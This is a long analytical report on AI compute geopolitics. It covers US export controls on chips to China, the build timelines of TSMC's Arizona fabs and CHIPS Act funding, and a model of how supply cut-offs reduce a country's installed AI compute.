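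Beijing could therefore bring back its October rule in January without drafting anything new. Toolmakers could continue until their stocks of parts ran out. The rule would also affect Chinese factories that depend on ASML and Tokyo Electron if those companies could not make replacement parts.

### Do chip bans speed up Chinese substitutes?

Nvidia argues that banning its chips strengthens its Chinese competitors. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei or Cambricon instead, and the two chipmakers and their suppliers use the money to expand. Jensen Huang told investors in May 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition would only make them stronger.

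Chinese suppliers have gained customers. Cambricon's revenue rose 108 per cent in the first half of 2026. Chinese technology executives told Bloomberg Intelligence in June that they planned to spend 46 per cent of their accelerator budgets on domestic chips over the next year, up from 30 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware.

McGuire replies that Huawei lacks the advanced equipment to make enough chips, however many customers it has. Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit in 2026. If they are right, a ban on Nvidia's chips reduces China's computing power by more than Chinese companies can replace.

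The dates only partly support Nvidia's argument. SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, a month before the first letter restricting Nvidia's exports. From then until April 2025, Chinese companies could legally buy an adapted Nvidia chip about 80 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei still shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024. TSMC made many of the dies for Huawei's 2024 and 2025 accelerators before the H20 ban, so that ban can't explain most of the growth. The earlier bans may have contributed by making Chinese buyers doubt they could rely on Nvidia.

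Prices and volumes support McGuire's view for 2026. Huawei raised its prices and asked some customers to find their own HBM. If it had too few customers, it would have unsold chips or lower its prices. Its domestic suppliers could provide HBM for only about 240,000 accelerators, and more orders would not have increased that supply within the year.

The H200s and AMD chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would have roughly matched Huawei's output for the whole year, but Beijing kept most of them out, partly to protect domestic suppliers. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese industry observers who say that China will keep replacing foreign chips with domestic ones whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, selling China more Nvidia chips would do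 little to slow that shift.

Nvidia's argument is more plausible for later years, because a company that earns more in 2026 can pay for factories that open in 2028. SMIC's net profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026. But equipment controls limit what the money can buy. Epoch AI projects that, with Chinese HBM, Huawei could make accelerators equivalent to only about one million H100s in 2028, or around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. If China reaches the target that Nikkei reported, 100,000 advanced wafers a month by early 2028, the controls will have been weaker than McGuire believes.

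Chip bans may help Huawei sooner in software than in chip production. Its programming tools are less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek reportedly returned to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. Epoch AI expects the tools to improve as more Chinese developers use them and report problems. That improvement depends more on gaining users than on obtaining lithography machines, and the bans give Chinese developers a reason to switch to Huawei.

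## New fabs: TSMC Arizona and the CHIPS Act

A government can also pay for new factories at home, but this takes longer than any other measure. TSMC's first fab (chip factory) in Arizona began volume production 53 to 55 months after the company announced it, and the second is on course to take 55 to 57 months. Wafers made in Arizona mostly still have to go to Asia to be made into accelerators. Subsidies and tariffs can persuade a company to start building, but they do little to speed up the work that follows.

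### The first fab, stage by stage

TSMC announced the project in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. The planned investment was $12 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. In July 2023, TSMC postponed production to 2025 because it could not find enough workers experienced in installing advanced equipment. It then brought in technicians from Taiwan and made up the delay. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, the year originally planned.

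| Stage | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | Announcement, May 2020 | Construction begins, April 2021 | 11 |
| Construction | April 2021 | Ceremony for first machines, December 2022 | 20 |
| Tool installation | December 2022 | First test wafers, April 2024 | 16 |
| Qualification | April 2024 | Volume production, October–December 2024 | 6–8 |

The stages overlapped, since builders were still at work when the first machines arrived. Tool installation and qualification together took longer than construction.

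Permits probably caused less of the delay than the shortage of skilled workers. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) estimates that permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, which sets time limits for some approvals. But *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was still applying for permits for its fourth Arizona fab in January 2026 and had begun preparing the site by July. If that work required the permits, TSMC received them within about six months of January.

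Nvidia waited longer than Apple and AMD for production in Arizona. Patel and colleagues report that most early production there consisted of Apple phone processors and AMD processor dies of around 100 square millimetres, while TSMC continued to make Nvidia's dies of almost 800 square millimetres in Taiwan. Smaller dies have higher yields, which suits a new fab. Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona on 17 October 2025, 65 months after TSMC announced the fab.

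### The later fabs

TSMC announced the second fab in December 2022 and expected production in 2026. It later postponed production to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that by October 2026 TSMC was installing machines and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) reported that TSMC planned to begin installation between July and September 2026. Installation and qualification should therefore take 9 to 14 months, compared with 22 to 24 at the first fab. TSMC now has trained staff in Arizona. At a 2026 symposium, it told Tom's Hardware and others that software for comparing machine settings had cut the time needed to validate new tools and reach volume production by more than 20 per cent. The second fab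 will still take slightly longer overall than the first, because the acceleration made up for only part of the earlier postponement.

The schedule for the third fab is less certain. 周, in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, expects it to contribute from 2028 at the earliest. Trading Center reports in *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* that TSMC's official target is the end of the decade. Chen reports that machines are due in September 2027. If installation and qualification take between 9 months, as at the second fab, and 24 months, as at the first, volume production will begin between June 2028 and September 2029.

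| Fab | Process | Status in early December 2026 | Volume production | Source for date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4-nanometre | Producing | Fourth quarter of 2024 | TSMC |
| Second | 3-nanometre | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 | 张 |
| Third | 2-nanometre and A16 | Under construction | June 2028 to September 2029 | Calculated from Chen |
| Fourth | 2-nanometre and A16 | Early construction | No published date found | – |
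| Fifth | 2-nanometre or newer | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 | May 2029 to August 2030 | Calculated from earlier fabs |

The estimate for the fifth fab assumes 20 months of construction, followed by the same 9 to 24 months. It could be too optimistic, since the third fab will have taken about 29 months from the start of construction to its first machines.

TSMC eventually plans to have ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. When analysts asked about the latest $100 billion on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule.

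### Kumamoto, Tainan and Ohio

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months to go from the start of construction in April 2022 to volume production in late 2024, compared with 42 to 44 months in Arizona. The Japanese government approved its subsidy for the fab two months into construction, while TSMC's American award became final 43 months after construction began in Arizona.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Arizona because the Kumamoto fab makes much older kinds of chips, which need fewer steps and simpler machines. TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto has been slower. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware described its construction as stalled, after TSMC had switched its plans from 7-nanometre-class chips to 3-nanometre ones. Production is due in 2028.

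TSMC builds fabs fastest in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement, and its suppliers and experienced engineers are already nearby.

A subsidy did not keep Intel's Ohio project on schedule when the company had too few customers. Intel announced the project in January 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. In November 2024 it won up to $7.9 billion in CHIPS Act grants for its projects in Ohio and three other states. Three months later it postponed the first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted to match spending to demand.

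### Lithography machines and cleanrooms

A fab for 3-nanometre chips needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. ASML usually delivers them about 12 to 18 months after the order. A company that orders when construction begins can have the machines by the time the building is ready, unless other customers have already reserved ASML's output.

Suppose a fab processes 25,000 wafers a month, each wafer needs 20 EUV steps, and a machine averages 100 wafers an hour including stoppages. The fab needs:

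25,000 × 20 ÷ (100 × 730 hours) = 6.8 machines

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, so a fab that needs seven would take almost eight weeks of ASML's output. Ten such fabs would need about 70 machines, or nearly 18 months of output. TSMC is also building fabs in Taiwan and Japan.

In July 2026 TSMC said it expected no bottlenecks because it plans capacity with toolmakers well in advance. By October it acknowledged that equipment was in short supply. An analyst on the July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028. If a government funds a new company in 2027, money alone may therefore not get that company machines much before 2028.

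The machines also need a cleanroom, a sealed space with filtered air, stable temperatures and connections for power, water and gases. TSMC had finished construction of the second Arizona fab by January 2026 but planned to bring in machines at least six months later. Some of that time was probably needed to fit out the cleanroom and its utilities. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC hires separate contractors to construct the building, install its internal systems and connect the machines, and it brought long-standing partners from Taiwan to Arizona. A new builder would have to find people with the same experience.

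### When the CHIPS Act money arrived

The CHIPS and Science Act became law on 9 August 2022, 16 months after TSMC began construction in Arizona. The Act provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. The Commerce Department announced preliminary terms with TSMC in April 2024, about 20 months after enactment, and finalised the award in November 2024, at about 27 months. TSMC could receive up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. It received the first $1.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024, as its first Arizona fab was entering volume production.

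The grant therefore could not have paid for the first fab while it was being built, though TSMC may have started building because it expected support. The third fab is a better test of the act, because TSMC announced it on the same day as the preliminary award. On the schedule above, the third fab will begin volume production about six to seven years after Congress passed the law.

The grant covers about 10 per cent of the $65 billion TSMC planned to spend on the first three fabs. The act's tax credit could be worth more. Congress raised it from 25 to 35 per cent in 2025, so a company that spends $20 billion on eligible buildings and equipment can receive $7 billion. To qualify, a project must begin construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before that deadline. The deadline may have influenced the timing, although customers were also asking for more capacity.

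Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility", partly because an earlier TSMC fab in Washington state had cost far more to run than expected. So far TSMC can afford the extra cost in Arizona. It expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin, which is about 66 per cent, by almost 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years.

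With margins that high, customers' orders probably matter more to TSMC than the grant. Patel and colleagues argue that the overseas fabs serve foreign governments that want to depend less on Taiwan. Their argument fits the original decision in 2020 better than the acceleration since 2025, as AI companies have asked for more chips than TSMC could make.

Local incentives can still affect where TSMC builds. It has told officials in Texas that a property tax reduction would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, Hindustan Times reports.

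### Why an American wafer is not yet an American accelerator

TSMC can process a Blackwell wafer in Arizona but has no plant there to join the dies to HBM. Tom's Hardware lists 11 TSMC advanced packaging plants, all in Taiwan. The wafers therefore go to Taiwan for packaging, and the accelerators come back, often after another company has built them into servers. Air freight adds only about a week in each direction, so the main disadvantage is continued dependence on Taiwan.

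The memory comes from Asia too. SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM in South Korea, while Micron makes its memory chips for HBM mainly in Japan and Taiwan. SK Hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana and plans to start production there in 2028, but the memory chips would still come from South Korea.

Packaging plants in the US are due to open at about the same time. Amkor broke ground on a plant in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to begin production in early 2028. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for a permit to build its own first packaging plant there. If production begins two years or more after construction starts, that plant will not produce much before late 2028.

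Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's EMIB-T technology as an alternative. But a designer has to adapt an accelerator to Intel's process and test it, so Intel could not take over Blackwell packaging at short notice.

### What a chip tariff can change within a year

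A tariff makes imported chips more expensive from the day it takes effect. Buyers who expect one can import early, and server makers can move some assembly to the United States within months. A credible threat of a tariff can also produce investment announcements quickly. But a tariff cannot add much to American wafer output within a year, because any increase that soon depends on fabs already close to completion.

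Suppose the government imposes a tariff on 1 January 2027, and a company with permits, money and customers starts building a fab the same day. If it built as quickly as TSMC did in Arizona, volume production would start between June 2029 and September 2030. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the company would have to believe his successor would keep the tariff. Until the fab opened, American data centres would pay more for the same imported chips. A 25 per cent tariff would add $12,500 to the price of a $50,000 accelerator.

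The government has tried to avoid that cost. The tariff of January 2026 that applied to China-bound H200s exempted chips for American data centres. The trade deal that the United States announced with Taiwan the same week also links exemptions to construction. While a Taiwanese company builds a fab in the United States, it can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of the chip tariffs. After completion, the limit falls to 1.5 times. For a fab of 25,000 wafers a month, this means:

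- 25,000 × 2.5 = 62,500 wafers a month during construction
- 25,000 × 1.5 = 37,500 wafers a month afterwards

This rewards companies for starting soon but gives them less reason to finish quickly. To prevent delays, the government would have to limit how long a project can count as under construction.

### If shipments from Taiwan stopped

TSMC does not publish current capacity for its first Arizona fab. In 2022 it said the first two fabs would together process more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 25,000 a month each. Apple's orders provide a rough check. Tim Cook expected Apple to receive more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, according to Trading Center. If each measures 100 square millimetres, about 640 fit on a wafer. If 90 per cent of them work, Apple needs:

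100,000,000 ÷ (640 × 0.9) ÷ 12 = 14,500 wafers a month

AMD and Nvidia also have chips made there, so a capacity of 25,000 is plausible.

Demand for accelerator wafers can be estimated from Nvidia's sales. Its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, at the $50,000 per accelerator assumed earlier, represents about 717,000 accelerators a month. If each has two large dies, 60 dies fit on a wafer and 70 per cent work, Nvidia needs:

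717,000 × 2 ÷ (60 × 0.7) = 34,000 wafers a month

If Nvidia accounts for 60 per cent of accelerator production, the whole industry needs about 57,000. Arizona could then supply:

| Use of the Arizona fab | Wafers a month for accelerators | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Every wafer goes to accelerators | 25,000 | 44 per cent |
| Apple keeps its 14,500 wafers | 10,500 | 18 per cent |

These shares are upper limits. The first fab uses a 4-nanometre process, so it can make Blackwell dies but not Rubin dies or Google's latest TPUs, which need 3-nanometre lines. AI servers also contain ordinary processors and networking chips. On the earlier estimates, AI chips of all kinds use about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, or some 120,000 a month at its main site. All of Arizona's output would be 21 per cent of that larger number, which still excludes the 5-nanometre family.

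The supply of finished accelerators would fall much further, because TSMC's packaging plants would be cut off as well. Amkor does some advanced packaging in South Korea, where most HBM is made, so it could finish some accelerators. But it would have to qualify its lines for Blackwell, which uses a different packaging method from the H200.

Arizona's wafer output might not last either if shipments from Taiwan stopped for long. Patel and colleagues report that the fab still relies largely on suppliers and engineers in Asia. In 2025 an outage at its gas supplier, Linde, sent impure gases into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. In a long cutoff, the fab would have to replace many suppliers at once while competing for the same materials with everyone else who had relied on Taiwan.

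## The delays compared, and their effect on installed compute

A government can stop deliveries of finished chips in a day, whereas TSMC needed more than four years to bring its first Arizona fab into volume production. The effect of a stop on a country's installed compute depends on how fast that compute would otherwise have grown. At the latest estimated growth rate, after a year without deliveries a country has 38 per cent of the computing power it would have had. If a quarter of the planned deliveries still arrive, it has 54 per cent.

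### The eight cases in one table

| Case | Decision to legal effect | Legal effect to changed shipments | Changed shipments to changed compute | What absorbed the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips for China | 0–14 days | Same day | 2–6 months | Weaker replacement chips |
| H200 licences | 38 days | 4–6 months | About 2 months for chips that Beijing let in | Beijing's import limits |
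| Remote-access rule | 3 days | About a week | Up to 90 days from legal effect, if operators comply | Grace period; chips already in China |
| Smuggling | None, as the exports were already illegal | 11–45 months from first known shipment or order to first arrest, charge or plea | No loss of chips already in China | New front companies |
| HBM control | 29 days | Same day, after a rush of purchases | Up to 17–19 months | Stored memory |
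| Car chips, 2021 | No legal order | Within 6 months of Germany's appeal | 7–8 months to car plants; no AI compute | Capacity taken from other industries |
| Equipment controls | 0 days in the US; Japan and the Netherlands followed after 9–11 months | Up to 4 more months for Dutch machines | Up to 3 years or more | Stored machines |
| TSMC Arizona | 27 months from CHIPS Act to final award | 53–55 months from announcement to volume production | About 4 months, with packaging in Taiwan | Existing fabs in Asia |

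The Arizona row has two starting points because TSMC announced the fab before Congress passed the act. In the first row, the low end of the range is the roughly two months a finished accelerator takes to become part of a running server. The high end of six months comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which allows one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its use, partly because Nvidia may record a sale when it supplies a server maker.

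Deliveries stopped faster than they resumed in every case where both happened, as with the H20 and Nexperia's parts. Any one of several parties can stop a delivery, but all of them have to agree before it resumes.

A long ban can also leave a country with nowhere to put new chips if companies stop building data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, where buildings took about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to full operation. It assumes that filling a finished building with servers takes three months. Companies that keep building during a ban could therefore restore their compute within months of its end, while those that stop may need two years.

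The cases differ most in what determined whether and how quickly a measure affected buyers. TSMC could find capacity for car chips in 2021 because they were a small part of its business, which is no longer true of AI chips. Stockpiles delayed the effect of the memory and equipment controls far longer than the law did. Other governments' consent mattered most for the H200, which Beijing kept out of China, and for lithography machines, which only the Dutch government could restrict quickly.

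Every American export control in the table took legal effect within 38 days. Officials would gain little by drafting faster, except when buyers use the notice to stock up, as they did with HBM.

### How fast AI compute is growing

Published growth rates measure different things. Epoch AI's chip sales data, which begin in 2022, show total computing capacity growing about 3.3 times a year. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a lower rate of 2.5 times a year for the compute of the chips sold each quarter.

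That last rate describes additions, so it has to be converted into growth of the stock. Suppose the stock rose from 1 to 3 in 2025, an addition of 2. If additions grow 2.5-fold, they come to 5 in 2026, and the stock grows by a factor of:

(3 + 5) ÷ 3 = 2.7

In 2027 the factor would be just under 2.6. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also lists 2.6 for the growth of compute capacity over a year, in a figure published on 18 November 2026. The calculations below therefore use 2.6. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

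### What a cut-off leaves

Let G be the factor by which a country's compute would have grown each year, and L the share of its planned additions that still arrives after a cut-off. After t years, the country has this fraction of what it would have had:

[1 + L(Gᵗ − 1)] ÷ Gᵗ

The country starts with 1 unit and would have reached Gᵗ. It planned to add Gᵗ − 1 and receives the share L of that. L covers smuggled chips, permitted sales and anything that domestic factories make. With a quarter still arriving, the result after one year is:

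(1 + 0.25 × 1.6) ÷ 2.6 = 0.54

| Planned growth a year | Share still arriving | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | None | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| 2.6 times | A quarter | 72% | 54% | 36% |
| 2.6 times | Half | 81% | 69% | 57% |
| 1.3 times | None | 88% | 77% | 59% |

At the older growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a complete cut-off lasting a year would leave installed compute at 30 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. If a quarter of the new supply still arrived, the figure would be 48 per cent.

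A cut-off works sooner when growth is fast because most of the compute then comes from new chips, which are the ones a ban blocks. Chips less than a year old provide 62 per cent of installed compute when the total grows 2.6 times a year, but only 23 per cent when it grows 1.3 times a year.

Fast growth also makes mistakes more serious for the government imposing the control. If it acts a month late, the country has 8 per cent more compute when deliveries stop, compared with 2 per cent at the slower rate. If a quarter of deliveries leak through, they add 40 per cent to the country's original compute in the first year, compared with 7.5 per cent. Over the years, the fraction left approaches L, so the result eventually depends almost entirely on leakage.

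### Stockpiles, chips in transit and old chips

At a growth rate of 2.6, a country adds about 8 per cent to its compute each month. If it has stored enough chips for nine months at its current rate of purchase, the stockpile equals about 72 per cent of its installed compute. Once it has installed them all, a year after a complete cut-off, it has:

(1 + 0.72) ÷ 2.6 = 66 per cent

That is much better than 38 per cent. But the stockpile lasts less than seven months, because the country had planned to buy more each month.

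Chips that companhave bought but not yet switched on have a similar effect. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. A buyer with the same backlog could keep adding compute for three to six months after its last purchase. A year after that purchase, it would have 49 to 62 per cent of its planned compute.

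Chip retirement matters less. If a tenth of the chips fail or become too costly to run each year, and the country can't replace them, a complete cut-off leaves 35 per cent after a year instead of 38. Owners who can't buy new chips will probably also keep old ones running longer.

### How much still arrived in China

Nvidia's sales after the rule of October 2023 provide a real value for L. In the third quarter of 2023, by Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's A800s and H800s together had the arithmetic performance of about 65,700 H100s. In the fourth quarter the figure fell to 22,800. Sales of the H20 had brought it back only to 48,700 by the last quarter of 2024. Over the same five quarters, Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s grew 2.6-fold. If its chips for China had kept pace, they would have reached about 172,500, so the share that arrived was:

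48,700 ÷ 172,500 = 28 per cent

Including the first Blackwell chips in the comparison would lower the share to about 17 per cent. The loss was smaller for running models than for training them, because the H20 has fast memory.

Smuggling and domestic production raise China's share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and puts the median at roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents, which fits Epoch AI's estimate from customs records that about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States.

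Chinese companies may make the equivalent of 1.1 million H200s in 2026. The smuggled servers that SemiAnalysis found in trade statistics would add about half a million H100 equivalents if all of them contained Blackwells. China would then end the year with about 3.6 million. If its stock had grown as fast as the world's, it would have reached:

2 million × 2.6 = 5.2 million

So China has about 69 per cent of the compute it needed to keep its share of the world's total, the same as in the table's row where half the chips still arrive. Each of these inputs could be far off, and the calculation leaves out the small number of H200s that Beijing allowed in.

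Domestic factories may cover less of the gap later, even as they expand. Huawei's share of Nvidia's output could fall from almost 4 per cent in 2026 to about 1 per cent in 2028. If Nvidia still supplied 60 per cent of the world's compute, Huawei would supply about 0.6 per cent, a sixteenth of what China would need to keep a 10 per cent share. But Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

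### Removing compute that is already in use

The formula assumes that a country keeps the chips it has, but a country can lose access to chips it rents. IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that the Chinese consultancy Hutong Research puts the overseas share at roughly 30 per cent.

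A rule that ended all renting of compute to Chinese companies would cut their total compute to 70 to 75 per cent of its previous level on the same day. Ending all smuggling would work much more slowly, because the chips already in China would keep running. If the other 80 per cent of planned additions still arrived, China would have 88 per cent of its planned compute after a year, and would approach 80 per cent only after several more years.

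The loss would have grown over time. Before the rule, IFP projected that remote access could provide about a third of China's compute by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

Some tenants seem to have left before the February deadline. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* relays a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asian data centres. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could replace much of the compute that Chinese companies rent. If the 3.6 million H100 equivalents in China are three quarters of its total and it rents the rest, it stands to lose about 1.2 million, and the H200s could replace half of that. Beijing would have to let them in, and Nvidia would have to resume deliveries of any it still owns.

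### What the model leaves out

Better software lets a developer get the same result from fewer chips. If it halved the compute needed for a task every year, then after one year a country with 38 per cent of its planned compute could do 77 per cent as much as it had planned with the old software. But its foreign competitors can use better methods too. Efficiency reduces the gap between countries only if developers who are short of chips find methods that others don't use, or can't use as well.

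The model also counts only peak arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure and warns about its limits. Running AI agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents, measured by an index that includes both, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. With G at 4.6, a complete cut-off leaves 22 per cent after a year. Software also handicaps Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

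A national total does not show who uses the chips or what they use them for. If a developer uses 40 per cent of its compute for training and 60 per cent for serving users, and then loses a quarter of the total, it can protect all its training by cutting service from 60 to 35 per cent of the original total, a reduction of 42 per cent. Companies with other businesses can also move chips to AI development from advertising or shopping recommendations. Location also matters because a large training run needs many connected chips. Huawei's Horinger site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, while the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

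### Assessments of the effect on Chinese developers

Most assessments agree that the controls have reduced Chinese developers' access to compute, but they disagree about how much this has mattered. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* assesses the controls' effects on China's chipmaking, the quality of its models and its share of the AI infrastructure market. It finds that equipment controls significantly slowed chipmaking, but that chip controls did not prevent Chinese labs from producing highly competitive models. The chip controls may have made it harder to offer those models to many users.

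Reporting from mid-2025 supports this. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slow service, usage limits and dropped connections. Days after releasing its Kimi K2 model, the Beijing company Moonshot AI admitted that the model was very slow. The article draws on a handful of companies rather than industry-wide data, but the problems it describes are what one would expect if developers protected training at their users' expense.

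Two studies emphasise efficiency. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argues that Chinese labs are adapting to hardware limits and uses DeepSeek as its main example. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (June 2026) compares the history of the controls with the hardware that DeepSeek used. It concludes that the controls raised costs and uncertainty, and that Chinese developers responded with models that need less compute. DeepSeek is weaker evidence about the effects of a complete cut-off, because it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally.

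Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* considers the same adjustments a sign of success. It cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with about a third of the yield, and argues that the controls were meant to force companies to use worse hardware or rent abroad. McGuire reaches a similar conclusion from production estimates, calculating that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. On the figures above, those chips would have more than tripled China's stock in a year, a faster rate of growth than the world's.

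The shortage is due to a lack of capital as well as the controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese start-ups have far less capital than their American competitors. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without the controls, they might have been unable to buy enough chips to keep pace. The model does not account for this, so it may overstate the controls' effect.

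Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (February 2026) argued that strict controls might be ineffective and deprive American suppliers of a large market. It based this partly on the claim that AI progress had plateaued. Later measurements contradict that claim. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, more than twice the rate for earlier kinds of model.

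The gap between the best American and Chinese AI models offers a rough test of the compute model. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, China, with 10 per cent of the world's compute, is just over two years behind the United States, with 72 per cent. But Hindustan Times reports that Chinese developers have for some time been about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar figure for hacking skills. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in that area. Compute alone therefore overstates the gap in models. Rented chips explain a little of the difference, and efficient training explains more. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, may also have helped, though several Chinese labs deny relying on it.

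Compute may be a better guide to changes in the gap. A country that drops to 70 to 75 per cent of its planned compute has as much as it would have had about four months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could widen from three to six months to about nine, an increase of three to six months. The four-month delay falls within that range, but the wider gap is a forecast and also reflects American companies' efforts to prevent distillation, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

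Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay his company's next models. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, as well as profits from other businesses. Smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have neither, and need new models to attract investors. Companies that build applications on existing models have noticed little effect, according to an education technology founder quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, because few train their own.
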